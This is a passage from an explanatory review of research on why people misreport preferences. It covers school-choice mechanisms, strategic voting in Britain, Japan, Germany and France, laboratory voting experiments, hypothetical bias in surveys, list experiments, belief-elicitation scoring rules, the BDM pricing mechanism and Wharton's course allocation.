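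When Kapor and colleagues ignored the survey and assumed that families knew their chances, they found that DA would make the average family worse off by 1.8 miles. If a family underestimates its chances at its favorite school and lists another school first, that assumption makes the family seem to like the other school more than it does. The analysis then overstates how much the family benefits when IA assigns it to that school.

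The sizes of these effects are much less certain than their direction. The estimated gain from DA is 3.9 miles, with a plausible range of 2.3 to 7.6. In a simpler model that leaves out families' decisions about whether to apply or accept a place, the estimate falls to 0.9 miles. Without the survey data, that model favors IA by 0.2 miles. The New Haven result is an average across households. About 40% would be better off under DA, 30% would see no change, and some 30% would be worse off. Poorer families gain more than richer ones in the estimates, although the difference could be due to chance.

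A district that kept IA instead would find it hard to inform families well enough. In simulations that reduced all of families' errors together, welfare improved only modestly until the errors had almost disappeared. Correcting only the misunderstanding about list order would bring a welfare gain of 1.7 miles out of a possible 4.5. A platform that tells applicants their chances would therefore have to be accurate and widely trusted to do as well as DA does with truthful reports.

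DA's advantage depends on truthful reports, and many people misreport under DA too. Kapor and colleagues simulated DA with lists of up to four schools to see how much this matters. If everyone is truthful, the average gain over the actual system is 3.5 miles. The gain is almost the same if families leave out schools where their chance is below 5%, which fits evidence from college admissions that most such omissions are harmless. It falls to 1.9 miles if half of the families keep submitting the lists they used under the old mechanism, and to close to zero if all of them do.

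## Strategic voting in elections and voting experiments

Voters in an election with three or more candidates face a problem much like that of families under immediate acceptance (IA). Under plurality rule, each voter marks one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins. A voter whose favorite has no chance can vote for that favorite anyway, or she can help decide which of the leading candidates wins by voting for the one she dislikes less. Voting for the less disliked leader is strategic voting, which means voting for an option other than one's favorite to improve the result. A different voting rule may change when strategic votes help, but by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, no rule short of a dictatorship can ensure that they never do.

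Elections also differ from school assignment because every voter gets the same outcome and one vote almost never changes it. A family can lose a place at a good school by submitting the wrong list, but a voter who misjudges a race usually loses nothing. This makes mistakes harder to define in elections.

### Three ways to count strategic voters

Estimates of strategic voting range from 3% of voters to about 85%, largely because researchers count different things. Suppose 100 voters elect one of three candidates by plurality. A is the favorite of 46 voters, B of 44 and C of 10, and all ten C supporters prefer B to A. Polls show a close race between A and B with C far behind, so only the C supporters can gain by voting for someone other than their favorite. Three of them vote for B and seven vote for C. B wins by 47 votes to 46, although A would have won if everyone had voted truthfully.

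Suppose also that 67 of the 90 people who support A or B would desert their candidate if he or she were as far behind as C. The same election then has three rates of strategic voting:

- Strategic votes as a share of all voters: 3 of 100, or 3%.
- Strategic votes as a share of voters who could gain by one: 3 of 10, or 30%.
- Voters who would vote strategically if it paid: 70 of 100, or 70%.

The 3% depends heavily on how many people support a hopeless candidate. It would be zero with the same voters if C had not run. The 70% includes 67 people who are willing to vote strategically but whose ballots don't show it, because their favorite is one of the leaders. The 70% is higher than the 30% here because C's supporters are less willing to vote strategically than everyone else, which is plausible for a small party but not inevitable.

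### Comparing favorites with votes

The simplest way to measure strategic voting is to ask people in a survey which candidate or party they like best and how they voted. An early draft of *Expressive Voting and Its Cost* (Pons and Tricaud, 2017) cites survey estimates ranging from 3% of voters (André Blais and colleagues) to 17% (Niemi, Whitten and Franklin). Because these are shares of all voters, they would be low even if everyone were willing to vote strategically, as long as most people's favorites were in contention.

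Eggers and Vivyan (2019), in *Who votes more strategically?*, worked out which voters could gain. They used surveys of 24,923 people who voted in the British general elections of 2005, 2010 and 2015. Call a voter's favorite candidate 1. Let uₖ be how much the voter would like candidate k to win, and let pₖ(j) be the probability that k wins if the voter votes for j. The voter's incentive to vote strategically is

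τ = (max over j ≠ 1 of Σₖ pₖ(j)uₖ) − Σₖ pₖ(1)uₖ

The variable τ is the best result a voter can expect from voting for someone other than her favorite, minus the result she can expect from voting for her favorite. If τ is positive, she could gain from a strategic vote.

Eggers and Vivyan took u from respondents' 0-to-10 ratings of the parties. To estimate the probabilities, they treated the actual result in each constituency as the average of many possible results, and matched the spread of those results to the errors in pre-election forecasts. A single vote matters only if it makes or breaks a tie for first place, so τ depends on how likely each tie is and how much the voter cares who wins it.

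It is not always obvious which voters could gain by voting strategically. In Colne Valley in 2010, the Conservatives won and Labour finished just behind the Liberal Democrats. A Labour supporter's best vote was for the Liberal Democrats if she liked them almost as much as Labour, but for Labour if she disliked them almost as much as the Conservatives. Even a voter whose favorite is running second can gain by voting for the leader, if she likes the two about equally and strongly dislikes the candidate in third place.

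About a third of the respondents (8,066) could have gained from a strategic vote, and 38.7% of them cast the strategic vote that was best for them. Among the 16,857 for whom a truthful vote was best, 3.5% voted for the best alternative instead of their favorite. The large gap between these rates is good evidence that voters respond to the incentive, since random errors would be about as common in both groups. Overall, 12.5% of all respondents gained from a strategic vote and cast the best one, which is within the range of the older surveys.

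Whether voters desert their favorite depends on how much they would gain, as well as on whether they would gain at all. In the tenth of the sample with the most to gain, about half deserted their favorite. Far fewer people described their own vote as tactical. Some gave no reason, and others gave an ambiguous one, such as fear of a Conservative government.

In Britain, older and richer people were more likely to vote strategically when it could help them. The rate was 41% for people aged 60 and over and 32% for those under 30, and it was 43% for the richest third and 37% for the poorest. Education made little difference, but *Who Votes More Strategically? Evidence from Canada* found that better-educated and richer voters were both more strategic in Canada. The British age gap seems to reflect what people want from voting. Older respondents more often agreed that a vote for a small party is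 thrown away. Accounting for such attitudes shrank the age gap considerably, while accounting for how well informed people were did not.

Some political theorists welcome strategic voting because it gives people a reason to study the parties and the polls. Eggers and Vivyan object that the benefits go disproportionately to richer and older people, who already vote at higher rates. This resembles the complaint that IA rewards families who know how to use it. But they estimate that the effect is small: failing to vote strategically wastes about 3 percentage points more of young people's votes than of old people's, compared with a turnout gap of about 34 points.

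All these figures depend on what respondents say about their preferences and votes, and Pons and Tricaud note that errors could bias the estimates either way. A person who votes Labour only to stop the Conservatives may start to think of Labour as her favorite, which makes a strategic vote look truthful. But people also tend to claim that they voted for the winner, and someone who does so after voting for a small party she prefers will look strategic. Most of Eggers and Vivyan's respondents rated the main parties within three days after the election, when a rating could easily shift to fit the vote. Their findings on age and income were similar when they used ratings of party leaders, but people may adjust those ratings in the same way.

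### Inferring strategic voters from election returns

Election returns can provide some evidence of strategic voting because strategic voters respond to the state of the local race and purely truthful voters don't. Researchers build a structural model that specifies how each kind of voter would choose, then find the mix of voters that best fits the actual results.

Kawai and Watanabe (2013), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, use data from a Japanese general election to distinguish strategic voters, who consider where their vote could be decisive, from misaligned votes, which go to someone other than the voter's favorite. They estimate that between 63.4% and 84.9% of voters were strategic, but that only 1.4% to 4.2% of these strategic voters cast a misaligned vote, which is less than 4% of all votes. Most strategic voters had no reason to vote for anyone but their favorite.

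"Inferring Strategic Voting" argues that earlier studies estimated misaligned voting, in which people vote for someone other than their favorite candidate, and called it strategic voting. The difference matters for predicting what would happen if the candidates changed. If a popular candidate suddenly had no chance of winning, the small share of misaligned votes in the last election would be a poor guide to how many supporters would leave.

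Kawai and Watanabe report ranges because their model allows more than one outcome in the same race. If candidate A's opponents are divided between B and C, they could all vote for B or all vote for C, depending on what they expect each other to do. The high estimate of strategic voters also depends heavily on the model. Most of these voters cast the same ballot a truthful voter would have cast, so nobody can check the estimate by counting voters who abandoned their favorite candidate.

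### Germany's two votes

German voters cast two votes in the same election, one for a party list and one for a local candidate. The list votes determine how many seats each party gets, so supporters of a small party can usually vote for its list without wasting their vote. The local contest uses plurality rule, so the same voters may have reason to vote for a stronger candidate instead of their party's. Researchers can therefore detect strategic voting by comparing the two votes, without a survey.

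Pons and Tricaud (2018) report in a later draft that the economist Jörg Spenkuch used this comparison and found that about one third of voters behave strategically. But the list vote is not a perfect record of preferences. According to Gschwend's *Ticket-splitting and strategic voting under mixed electoral rules* (2007), some Germans vote strategically to protect a coalition. For example, a supporter of a large party may give her list vote to its smaller partner to help it get into parliament.

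A flaw in the German electoral system meant that a party could gain seats by receiving fewer votes. Spenkuch (2012) studied how voters reacted in *Please Don't Vote for Me*. According to Pons and Tricaud, he compared the affected district with districts that had normal incentives and concluded that at least 8% of voters in the affected district did not vote truthfully. This is strong evidence that some people vote strategically, because a party's supporters are unlikely to enjoy withholding their votes from it.

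Spenkuch's later paper, *Expressive vs. strategic voters* (2018), casts doubt on the idea of counting strategic voters. Neither the theory that people vote only to affect who wins nor theories in which they enjoy supporting their favorite could explain the main patterns in the German data, and voters did not divide neatly into types. The British results raise the same doubt. If about half of voters desert their favorite when they have most to gain, and far fewer do so when they have little to gain, some must be truthful in one race and strategic in another.

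### French runoffs with a third candidate

Pons and Tricaud avoided having to measure preferences by studying what happens when a third candidate enters a two-person race. French parliamentary and local elections usually have two rounds, a week apart. The top two candidates in the first round always qualify for the second. A third candidate qualifies only with votes from at least 12.5% of registered citizens. The candidate with the most votes in the second round wins.

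Pons and Tricaud used 7,257 races from ten elections between 1978 and 2015 to compare constituencies where the third candidate was just above or just below the threshold for qualifying for the second round. A constituency where that candidate got 12.6% is much like one where they got 12.4%, except that voters in the former may have three choices in the second round. If everyone voted only to affect the result, a third candidate who was clearly behind would get very few votes.

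The third candidate's presence raised the share of registered citizens who voted for any candidate by 7.8 percentage points and lowered the share who voted for one of the top two by 6.9 points. These estimates imply that 14.7% of registered citizens voted for the third candidate, compared with the 12.5% who had supported a candidate at the threshold a week earlier. Some earlier supporters may have left, but the candidate also gained new ones, perhaps including people whose favorites had been eliminated.

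The third candidate's voters fall into two groups. Without that candidate on the ballot, "loyal" voters would have stayed home or cast a blank or invalid ballot, so they apparently did not care which of the top two won, or refused to support either. "Switchers" would have voted for one of the top two, so they gave up a say in which of them won by voting for the third candidate. In the 2017 draft, whose estimates differ slightly, switchers made up between 45.5% and 72.7% of the third candidate's voters.

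Most switchers who would otherwise have voted for one of the top two would have chosen the one closer to the third candidate on the left–right scale. In 19.2% of races where the third candidate was to the left or right of both leaders and looked too weak to win, the third candidate's presence made the closer leader lose. In a typical case, a far-right candidate stays in a race between the left and the right, and the left wins. The losing leader would probably have beaten either rival in a two-person race, so the result was worse for most voters, including most of the switchers who caused it.

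The 19.2% estimate is quite imprecise. The 2017 draft gives the same estimate, with a standard error that implies a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 37%. Other calculations gave estimates from 10% to 21%, and the lowest was not statistically significant. The evidence that third candidates take votes from the leading candidate closer to them is much firmer than the evidence on how often they change the winner.

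Pons and Tricaud conclude that many people vote expressively, meaning that they value supporting their favorite in itself. If people had voted for the third candidate because they believed that candidate could still win, they should have been less willing to do so when the candidate was further behind. But the top two lost just as many votes when the third candidate's political camp had trailed both of theirs by at least 10 points in the first round. Pons and Tricaud also reason that voters hoping to influence the winner's policies or later elections would be more careful when the current race was close, but the effect was no smaller in close races.

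These results don't show that strategic voting is rare in France. Supporters of the third candidate who vote strategically choose one of the top two whether or not the third is running, so they don't show up in this comparison. The study measures how many people fail to vote strategically and how much harm this does, but not what share of the third candidate's supporters they are.

### Plurality, runoff, approval and ranked ballots in the laboratory

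Experimenters can pay voters according to who wins, as they pay students in school-choice experiments, and compare behavior under different rules. *Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules* (Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues, 2010) reports such an experiment with 734 participants in Paris, Lille and Montreal. Each group had 21 or about 63 voters, spread evenly over positions from 0 to 20 on a line. Five candidates, A to E, were at positions 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19. Each voter received 20 euros or Canadian dollars minus the distance between her position and the winner's, so a voter at 11 would get 19 if C won and 10 if A won.

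Each group held four elections in a row under one rule and saw the results after each. It then held four under another rule, with new positions. All groups used plurality and a two-round rule, in which the top two candidates go on to a runoff. Some groups also used a third rule, either approval voting or ranked ballots. Under approval voting, a voter can approve as many candidates as she likes, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. With ranked ballots, the count eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, passes those ballots to the next candidate on each, and repeats this until someone wins. Van der Straeten and colleagues call this the single transferable vote, but in the United States it is usually called ranked-choice voting.

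The table shows how demanding strategic voting is under each rule, and how participants behaved.

| Rule | What a strategic voter has to work out | What participants mostly did | Elections | C won | B or D won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | which candidate she likes best among those with a chance | voted strategically | 92 | 49% | 51% |
| Approval | which candidates she prefers to the likely winner | voted strategically | 24 | 79% | 21% |
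| Two-round | who might reach the runoff, and who would win it | followed rules of thumb | 92 | 54% | 45% |
| Ranked ballots | how each possible order of eliminations would end | voted truthfully | 16 | 0% | 100% |

Under the two-round rule, a voter whose favorite is sure to reach the runoff may do best to vote for a weak candidate she dislikes, because her favorite would easily beat that candidate in the runoff. Participants rarely seem to have reasoned this way. Van der Straeten and colleagues conclude that people vote strategically when the calculation is simple, and otherwise follow rules of thumb or vote truthfully.

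Over the four elections, votes concentrated on two candidates under plurality and on three under the two-round rule. This fits the political scientist Gary Cox's argument that voters in a runoff election have reason to concentrate on three candidates in the first round, because two advance to the second. *The Mechanical and Psychological Effects of Electoral Systems* describes his argument as an objection to the standard view that voters express their true preferences in the first round and leave the hard choices for the second. Pons and Tricaud also cite studies of real elections in which the top two candidates got more votes under plurality than under a runoff rule, although different rules may attract different candidates.

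The evidence is mixed on whether people become less strategic as the problem gets harder. Van der Straeten and colleagues cite experiments with three candidates in which voters seemed largely rational, even under a runoff rule. They also cite a committee experiment by Roberta Herzberg and Rick Wilson, who made strategic reasoning harder by lengthening the sequence of votes. Most participants voted truthfully, and there was little sign that the length of the sequence had the expected effect.

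### Strategic ranking under ranked-choice voting

C would have beaten any other candidate in a two-person race, yet never won with ranked ballots. Truthful voting can explain this. C was the closest candidate only for the voters at positions 9, 10 and 11, while each of the other candidates was closest for at least four voters. With few first-choice votes, C was likely to be eliminated before gaining from other voters' second and third choices.

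In a similar case, a false ranking helps the voters who submit it. Suppose 40 of 100 voters rank Left first, then Center, then Right. Another 35 rank Right first, then Center, then Left. The remaining 25 rank Center first, with 13 putting Left second and 12 putting Right second. With truthful ballots, the count eliminates Center, and Left beats Right by 53 to 47. If six of Right's supporters rank Center first instead, Center has 31 first places and Right has 29. The count then eliminates Right, and Center beats Left by 60 to 40, which all of Right's supporters prefer to a win for Left.

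The false ranking is hard to find. Under plurality, a voter only needs to know that her candidate is trailing. Here, Right is in second place and would reach the final count. Right's supporters have to foresee that Right would lose the final count, that Center would win if it got there, and that they can get Center there by ranking Right lower.

The laboratory evidence suggests that most people would miss this, but it comes from only 16 elections in four groups of 21 students, and the experimenters banned communication. In a real election, a party or campaign could work out how its supporters should rank the candidates and tell them, much as the parents' group in Boston did for its members. Individual voters would then not need to understand the count. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what people work out alone than of how often they would misreport in a ranked-choice election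 with organized campaigns.

### Whether a truthful vote can be a mistake

Of the British respondents who could have gained from a strategic vote, 61.3% did not cast the vote that served them best. The gain they passed up was tiny, though a researcher who compares votes with incentives can easily label them as mistaken. In Eggers and Vivyan's data, the largest expected gain from a strategic vote (τ) was about 0.0008 points on the 0 to 10 scale that voters used to rate the parties. In Oxford West and Abingdon in 2010, one of the closest races, the chance of a tie between the leaders was about 8 in 100,000, so even a voter who rated one of them at 10 and the other at 0 had very little at stake.

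Eggers and Vivyan describe the decision with a simple rule. Let b be the benefit a voter gets from supporting her favorite, whether from the act itself or from its effect on later elections, and let ε be the amount by which she underestimates τ. She votes strategically if

τ > b + ε

If a voter sees the race correctly, ε is zero, and a benefit of a thousandth of a point is enough to make the truthful vote her best choice. A Hungarian applicant who passes up a free chance of a tuition waiver makes a dominated choice. Voting for a hopeless favorite is not dominated, because it would be the voter's best choice if that candidate were unexpectedly tied for the lead.

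Strategic voters are harder to explain than sincere ones, because they give up the satisfaction of supporting their favorite for a tiny chance of changing the result. Some may overestimate that chance, and British respondents who thought their vote was more likely to matter responded more to the incentive to vote strategically. Others may choose among the serious candidates out of habit, which takes little effort.

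Another explanation is that people think about what their group should do. In the 2017 draft, Pons and Tricaud model voters who feel obliged to follow whichever rule would be best for everyone who shares their favorite candidate. This can explain strategic voting in large electorates, because a group can decide a race even when no single member could. By the same reasoning, sticking with a third candidate can count as a mistake even if no single vote made a difference, because the French voters who did so sometimes together elected the candidate they liked least.

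All of this assumes that people vote to influence who wins. *Voting as communicating* (McMurray, 2017) notes that much of the theory of voting considers it a hallmark of rationality to focus on the rare cases in which one vote is decisive. People may also vote to tell politicians or other citizens what they want. For example, a voter who wants a small party to grow may lose nothing she values by voting for it in a race it can't win. The French results offer little support for communication as the main motive, but Eggers and Vivyan could not tell whether young people were less strategic because they enjoy expressing a view or because they care more about future elections.

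## Surveys and preference questionnaires

Survey respondents often have no reason to think that their answers will change anything. A family that misreports to a school district may be trying to get a better school, whereas someone who tells an interviewer that she would pay $30 a year for cleaner rivers usually gets the same rivers and the same tax bill whatever she answers. Surveys still produce large errors, many of them in a predictable direction, even when respondents gain nothing from a false answer.

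Some respondents know what they want but are unwilling to report it, because another answer looks better to the interviewer or may bring about a policy they favor. Others are unable to report it because they misunderstand how the answer will affect them, have never worked out what they want, or face a form that doesn't let them express it. A promise of secrecy can help an embarrassed respondent but not one who has misread the instructions. The distinction between unwilling and unable respondents also matters for the surveys of residency applicants and voters described earlier, in which researchers relied on people's answers to find misreports made elsewhere.

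### Willingness to pay when nobody collects the money

Economists value things that have no market price, such as a wetland, by asking people what they would pay for them. Companies ask similar questions about new products. Researchers check these answers by comparing them with what people pay for the same good when the money is real. The stated sums are higher on average, and economists call the gap hypothetical bias.

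*Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* (2020), a meta-analysis of 462 observations from 87 studies, found that people overstate their valuations by a factor of two. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) found a median ratio of stated to actual value of only 1.35, based on 83 observations from 28 studies. Economists widely believed at the time that the factor was two or three.

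These figures may conflict less than they seem to, because Murphy and colleagues also found that a few very large ratios skewed the distribution. For example, five studies with ratios of 1, 1.2, 1.35, 1.6 and 8 would have a median of 1.35 but an average above 2.6. If the real distribution is at all similar, dividing every survey answer by two would overcorrect most of them.

The gap is also an imperfect measure of false answers, because people sometimes pay less than a good is worth to them. Suppose a conservation group asks for donations to buy a wood. A resident who values the wood at $50 may give nothing, hoping her neighbors will pay for it. A truthful survey answer of $50 would then look inflated compared with her donation.

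### Answers that might influence policy

The economists Richard Carson and Theodore Groves argue that many surveys give people incentives. They call a survey consequential if respondents care about the outcome and think their answers might affect it. Economic theory can then predict how people will answer, and whether the truth is their best answer depends on the form of the question. If respondents think nobody will act on the survey, every answer serves them equally well, so the theory can't predict which one they will give.

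Suppose a city asks residents whether it should build a park that would add a fixed sum t to everybody's taxes. The park is worth v to one resident, and she thinks that a "yes" from her raises the chance of its being built by ε. Compared with answering "no", answering "yes" is worth

ε(v − t)

to her. If ε is above zero, this is positive when the park is worth more to her than the tax and negative when it is worth less, so the truth is her best answer. The size of ε makes no difference to which answer is best.

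The argument depends on the payment being compulsory. If the city instead asks whether she would donate to a park fund, she has reason to answer "yes" even if she doesn't intend to give, because her answer makes the fund more likely and she can refuse to pay later. The argument also depends on offering only two options. With three possible parks, she may do best to support her second choice over a favorite that has no chance, just as in an election. If the city asks her to name the most she would pay, and she thinks it will average the answers, she can exaggerate to pull the average up.

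Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) describe the single yes-or-no question as the dominant format in this field. They note that researchers consider it incentive compatible, meaning that the truth is the respondent's best answer, if payment is compulsory and the survey is consequential. But each answer reveals only whether the respondent values the good at more or less than one stated price, and Lewis and colleagues warn that the resulting estimates of willingness to pay can be imprecise and unreliable. Asking for an exact sum gets more information from each person but loses the guarantee that the truth is the best answer.

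Christian Vossler, Maurice Doyon and Daniel Rondeau tested the argument in 2012 with a field experiment on a public good. Some participants made choices that bound them to pay, while others made choices with no direct financial consequences. The results suggest that people can answer truthfully without a binding payment if they think their answers have more than a weak chance of influencing policy. This partly supports Carson and Groves, but in their theory any chance above zero is enough, whereas actual respondents seem to need a chance they can take seriously. The effect of the belief itself is also hard to isolate, since people who trust a government to listen may differ in other ways from people who don't.

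### Sensitive questions and list experiments

Respondents can also have reasons for a false answer that have nothing to do with the purpose of the survey. They may want to look good to the interviewer, which researchers call social desirability bias, or they may fear the police. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that a topic produces this kind of bias only if the respondent:

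- has some person or group in mind, such as the interviewer, a spouse or the government, or even the respondent's own self-image;
- thinks that this person or group could learn the answer, at least roughly;
- thinks that they would prefer a particular answer; and
- expects some cost from failing to give it.

The list experiment is designed to remove the second condition. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group gets a short list of harmless items, and the other gets the same list plus the sensitive item. Everyone reports only how many items apply to them, so nobody has to reveal which ones. If the first group averages 1.2 items and the second averages 1.5, about 30% of people have the sensitive trait. If only 20% admit to it when asked directly, the direct question has a bias of −10 percentage points.

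A list experiment requires that people honestly count the items that apply to them and that adding the sensitive item doesn't change how they count the others. It also doesn't hide the sensitive answer of someone to whom every item applies, because the total reveals it.

Blair and colleagues searched for every list experiment conducted through 2017, published or not. In 264 experiments from 92 papers, they compared the list estimate with the estimate from a direct question. The table gives their pooled estimates in percentage points. A negative number means fewer people admitted to something directly than the list experiments implied.

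| Topic | Bias the researchers expected | Average bias | 95% interval | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling one's vote | underreporting | −8 | −13 to −4 | 19 |
| Voting in an election | overreporting | +7 | −1 to +14 | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | underreporting | +4 | −2 to +9 | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | underreporting | −1 | −7 to +4 | 12 |
| Attitudes toward gays and lesbians | underreporting | −1 | −8 to +6 | 16 |
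| Attitudes toward gays and lesbians | overreporting | −2 | −19 to +14 | 5 |
| Authoritarian regimes | underreporting | −8 | −16 to 0 | 13 |
| Authoritarian regimes | overreporting | +14 | +7 to +21 | 21 |

The largest bias is in declared support for authoritarian regimes, where an unwelcome answer could lead to prison. Blair and colleagues were surprised to find almost no bias for the three kinds of prejudice. Either people state these views openly, at least on the narrow questions asked, or they don't trust the list to hide their answers.

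*Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* corrects eleven errors in the article's text, where numbers differ from its table of results. The most important error is in the bias for attitudes toward gays and lesbians where researchers expected underreporting, which the text gives as +2 points instead of −1.0. None of the corrections changes the article's conclusions.

These averages can hide large biases in particular surveys. Half of all surveys in which people are likely to exaggerate their support for an authoritarian regime should have a bias between about 4 and 24 points, and some will fall well outside that range. Biases in opposite directions can also cancel out. In the United States, a Democrat may not want to admit suspecting electoral fraud, and a Republican may not want to admit doubting Donald Trump's claims of fraud. A survey could then get the national average right and be wrong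 about both parties. Blair and colleagues describe a 1994 survey on race with underreporting of about 10 points on policy questions and overreporting of about 10 points on questions such as interracial dating.

List experiments also produce very noisy estimates, so the small averages do not prove that people are honest. Under typical conditions, the variance is about 14 times that of a direct question. With 1,000 respondents, the list gives a more accurate estimate only if the direct question is off by more than 5.6 points, according to the *Errata*. By this standard, 98 of the 264 experiments were probably too small to improve on a direct question. Blair and colleagues cautiously suggest that the data rule out average biases of 10 or 15 points on most topics.

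Some false answers have nothing to do with embarrassment. Early comparisons with voting records found that American survey respondents overstated turnout by 10 to 15 points. List experiments would find a similar bias if embarrassment were the whole reason, but their estimate is 7 points, with an interval that includes zero. Blair and colleagues conclude that sensitivity explains at most a small part of the error and that people have often forgotten whether they voted, in which case they would give the same wrong answer in secret.

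### Paying people to report accurately

If respondents answer wrongly because they don't care, paying them for accurate answers should help. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested one of the most respected ways of doing this, the binarized scoring rule, in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. The rule pays people for reporting their beliefs, not their preferences, but it raises the same question as a strategyproof mechanism, which is whether people tell the truth when it is their best report.

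In the experiment, a computer picked either a red urn or a blue one. Participants knew the chance of red, for example 8 in 10, and had to report it. Let p be the true chance of red and q the reported chance. The rule gives the participant a chance of 1 − (1 − q)² of winning $8 if the urn is red, and 1 − q² if it is blue. Overall, the chance of winning is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

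Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when the report is true. Any false report therefore lowers the chance of winning by the square of the error. If the true chance is 80%, for example, reporting 70% lowers the chance of winning from 84% to 83%.

About 60 students took part in each version of the experiment. All of them read that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the largest chance of winning. The versions differed in what else participants learned about the payment. Some saw their chance of winning for each of the two urns whenever they considered a report. Others also had a calculator that combined the two chances into one overall chance. A third group got no numbers, and a fourth learned its chances only after each round.

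| What participants saw | False reports | False reports when the true chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for each urn | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| No numbers about the payment | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| Feedback after each round, first two rounds | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Feedback after each round, last two rounds | 34.2% | 40.6% |

People who saw exactly how the rule rewarded truthful reports, with the chances given as numbers, were about twice as likely to report falsely as people who only read that it did. Only 15% of the first group were truthful in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of the second.

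When participants saw their chances of winning the prize, their false reports tended to fall between the true number and 50%. A report of 50% gives a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn comes up, and several participants later gave this as their reason for choosing it. But when the red urn has an 80% chance of coming up, an honest report wins more often, because red comes up far more often than blue. Participants could evidently report the number they had read, since most did so when they saw no details of the payment. Many of those who saw the details either could not combine the chances for the two urns or preferred a safer-looking bet to the best one.

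Danz and colleagues roughly estimate what caused the false reports when the true chance was not 50%. About 38% would have occurred without the numbers, 25% came from failing to combine the two chances, and 37% from some other feature of the payment. This split is uncertain because the calculator's effect on all reports together could be due to chance.

In a separate test, they removed the question about beliefs. Participants were told how likely each urn was and chose the pair of chances they liked best. A large majority did not choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning, which makes it hard to blame misreporting on the wording of the belief question. A later review by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, distinguishes such direct tests of the incentives from indirect tests, which look at what people report within the mechanism. Most of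 the school-choice experiments described earlier are indirect tests.

False reports can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. They used the same payment rule when asking participants how well they thought they had done. When participants were not told the details of the rule, men were more overconfident than women, which helped explain why they competed more, as in the original experiment. When participants were told the details, their reports moved toward the middle and the gender gap in confidence disappeared.

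*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms that reports were pulled toward the middle, but it reanalyzes the original data, so it adds no new participants. The original experiment doesn't show that explanations are harmful in general. Every participant read that truthful reporting was best, but the additional numbers made a false report look attractive, and the penalty for small errors was so light that participants had little chance to notice the mistake.

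### A pricing task that many people misread

Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, studied the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism (BDM), which economists use to find out what an object is worth to someone. The owner names the lowest price she would accept, and the experimenter then draws a random offer. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells the object for the offered amount, not the price she named. Otherwise she keeps it.

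Suppose the object is a card that the experimenter will exchange for $2. If the owner asks for $3 and the offer is $2.50, she keeps a card worth $2 and misses a gain of 50 cents. If she asks for $1 and the offer is $1.50, she sells at a loss of 50 cents. Asking for $2 avoids both mistakes and never does worse than any other price, because her price determines only whether she sells.

Cason and Plott used an object with a known cash value, so they knew how much each subject should ask for. Many asked for a different amount. The errors are consistent with subjects thinking they would receive the price they named, as in an ordinary sale or a first-price auction. A subject who believed this would have good reason to ask for more than the object was worth.

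An experimenter who didn't know the card's value could easily mistake the inflated prices for real preferences. Economists have used BDM to argue that people's preferences depend on how a choice is presented, but Cason and Plott warn that misunderstanding the rules can produce results that look the same. Their subjects seem to have answered a different question from the one the experimenter asked, without trying to hide their preferences.

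Researchers disagree about what the subjects misunderstood. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, broadly replicated the results. They also compared behavior in BDM and in a real first-price auction, which should look alike if people confuse the two. In an early draft, they reported that this test did not support the first-price explanation. In another experiment, mentally tired subjects' choices looked more like random choices than first-price bids. The evidence that BDM often fails to measure a known value is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one explanation of why it fails.

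### Preferences that are hard to put on a form

Even someone who understands the incentives and wants to be truthful may be unable to express her preferences in the form a mechanism requires. A student choosing five courses from 25 has 53,130 possible schedules. She can't rank them all, so the school has to offer a shorter way of describing what she wants, which economists call a reporting language.

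Budish and Kessler (2022), in *Can Market Participants Report Their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, tested such a language with students at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. Wharton allocated courses with an auction in which students bid points. The proposed replacement, approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, gives students nearly equal budgets of artificial money. A computer looks for course prices at which demand roughly matches the number of seats, then buys each student the schedule that ranks highest in her report among those she can afford. In a large school, a single student barely affects the prices, so she has almost nothing to gain from a false report.

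Students reported a numerical value for each course they wanted. They could also adjust the value of a pair of courses, for example if the two were more useful together or covered the same material. This is much less work than ranking thousands of schedules, but it can't express every preference.

Suppose a student values each of three morning courses at 50. Any two are fine, but taking all three would exhaust her, which lowers their combined value by 60. She can express this only by taking 20 off each pair. This gives the correct value of 90 for all three, but it values any two at 80 instead of 100. If an afternoon course is worth 45 to her, the computer will rank that course plus one morning course, at 95, above two morning courses, even though she prefers the two morning courses.

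Students can also make mistakes when reporting preferences that the mechanism lets them express. Budish and Kessler asked students to choose between pairs of complete schedules and compared these choices with the numbers they had reported, to find out how often the reports were wrong. This let them study students' own preferences instead of preferences assigned by an experimenter. Choosing between two schedules is easier than assigning numbers to courses, but a student might rush the choice or change her mind, so a mismatch doesn't always mean that the earlier report was wrong.

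On the whole, students preferred the schedules they got from the new mechanism to those from the auction, and they envied other students' schedules less. Their reports were accurate enough to bring some of the benefits that theory predicted, and the experiment helped persuade Wharton to adopt the mechanism. But reporting mistakes noticeably harmed the results. Students found it harder to report how strongly they preferred one course to another than which one they preferred.

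Such a mistake can make a student miss out on a course even if she ranks all her courses correctly. Suppose finance is worth 90 to her and marketing 30, but she enters 90 and 85. If she can afford either finance with a course worth 60 or marketing with a course worth 70, the computer totals the first pair at 150 and the second at 155, so it buys the second, which is actually worth only 100 to her. DA uses only the ranking, so its applicants can't make this mistake.

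## Why people misreport when the truth is their best report

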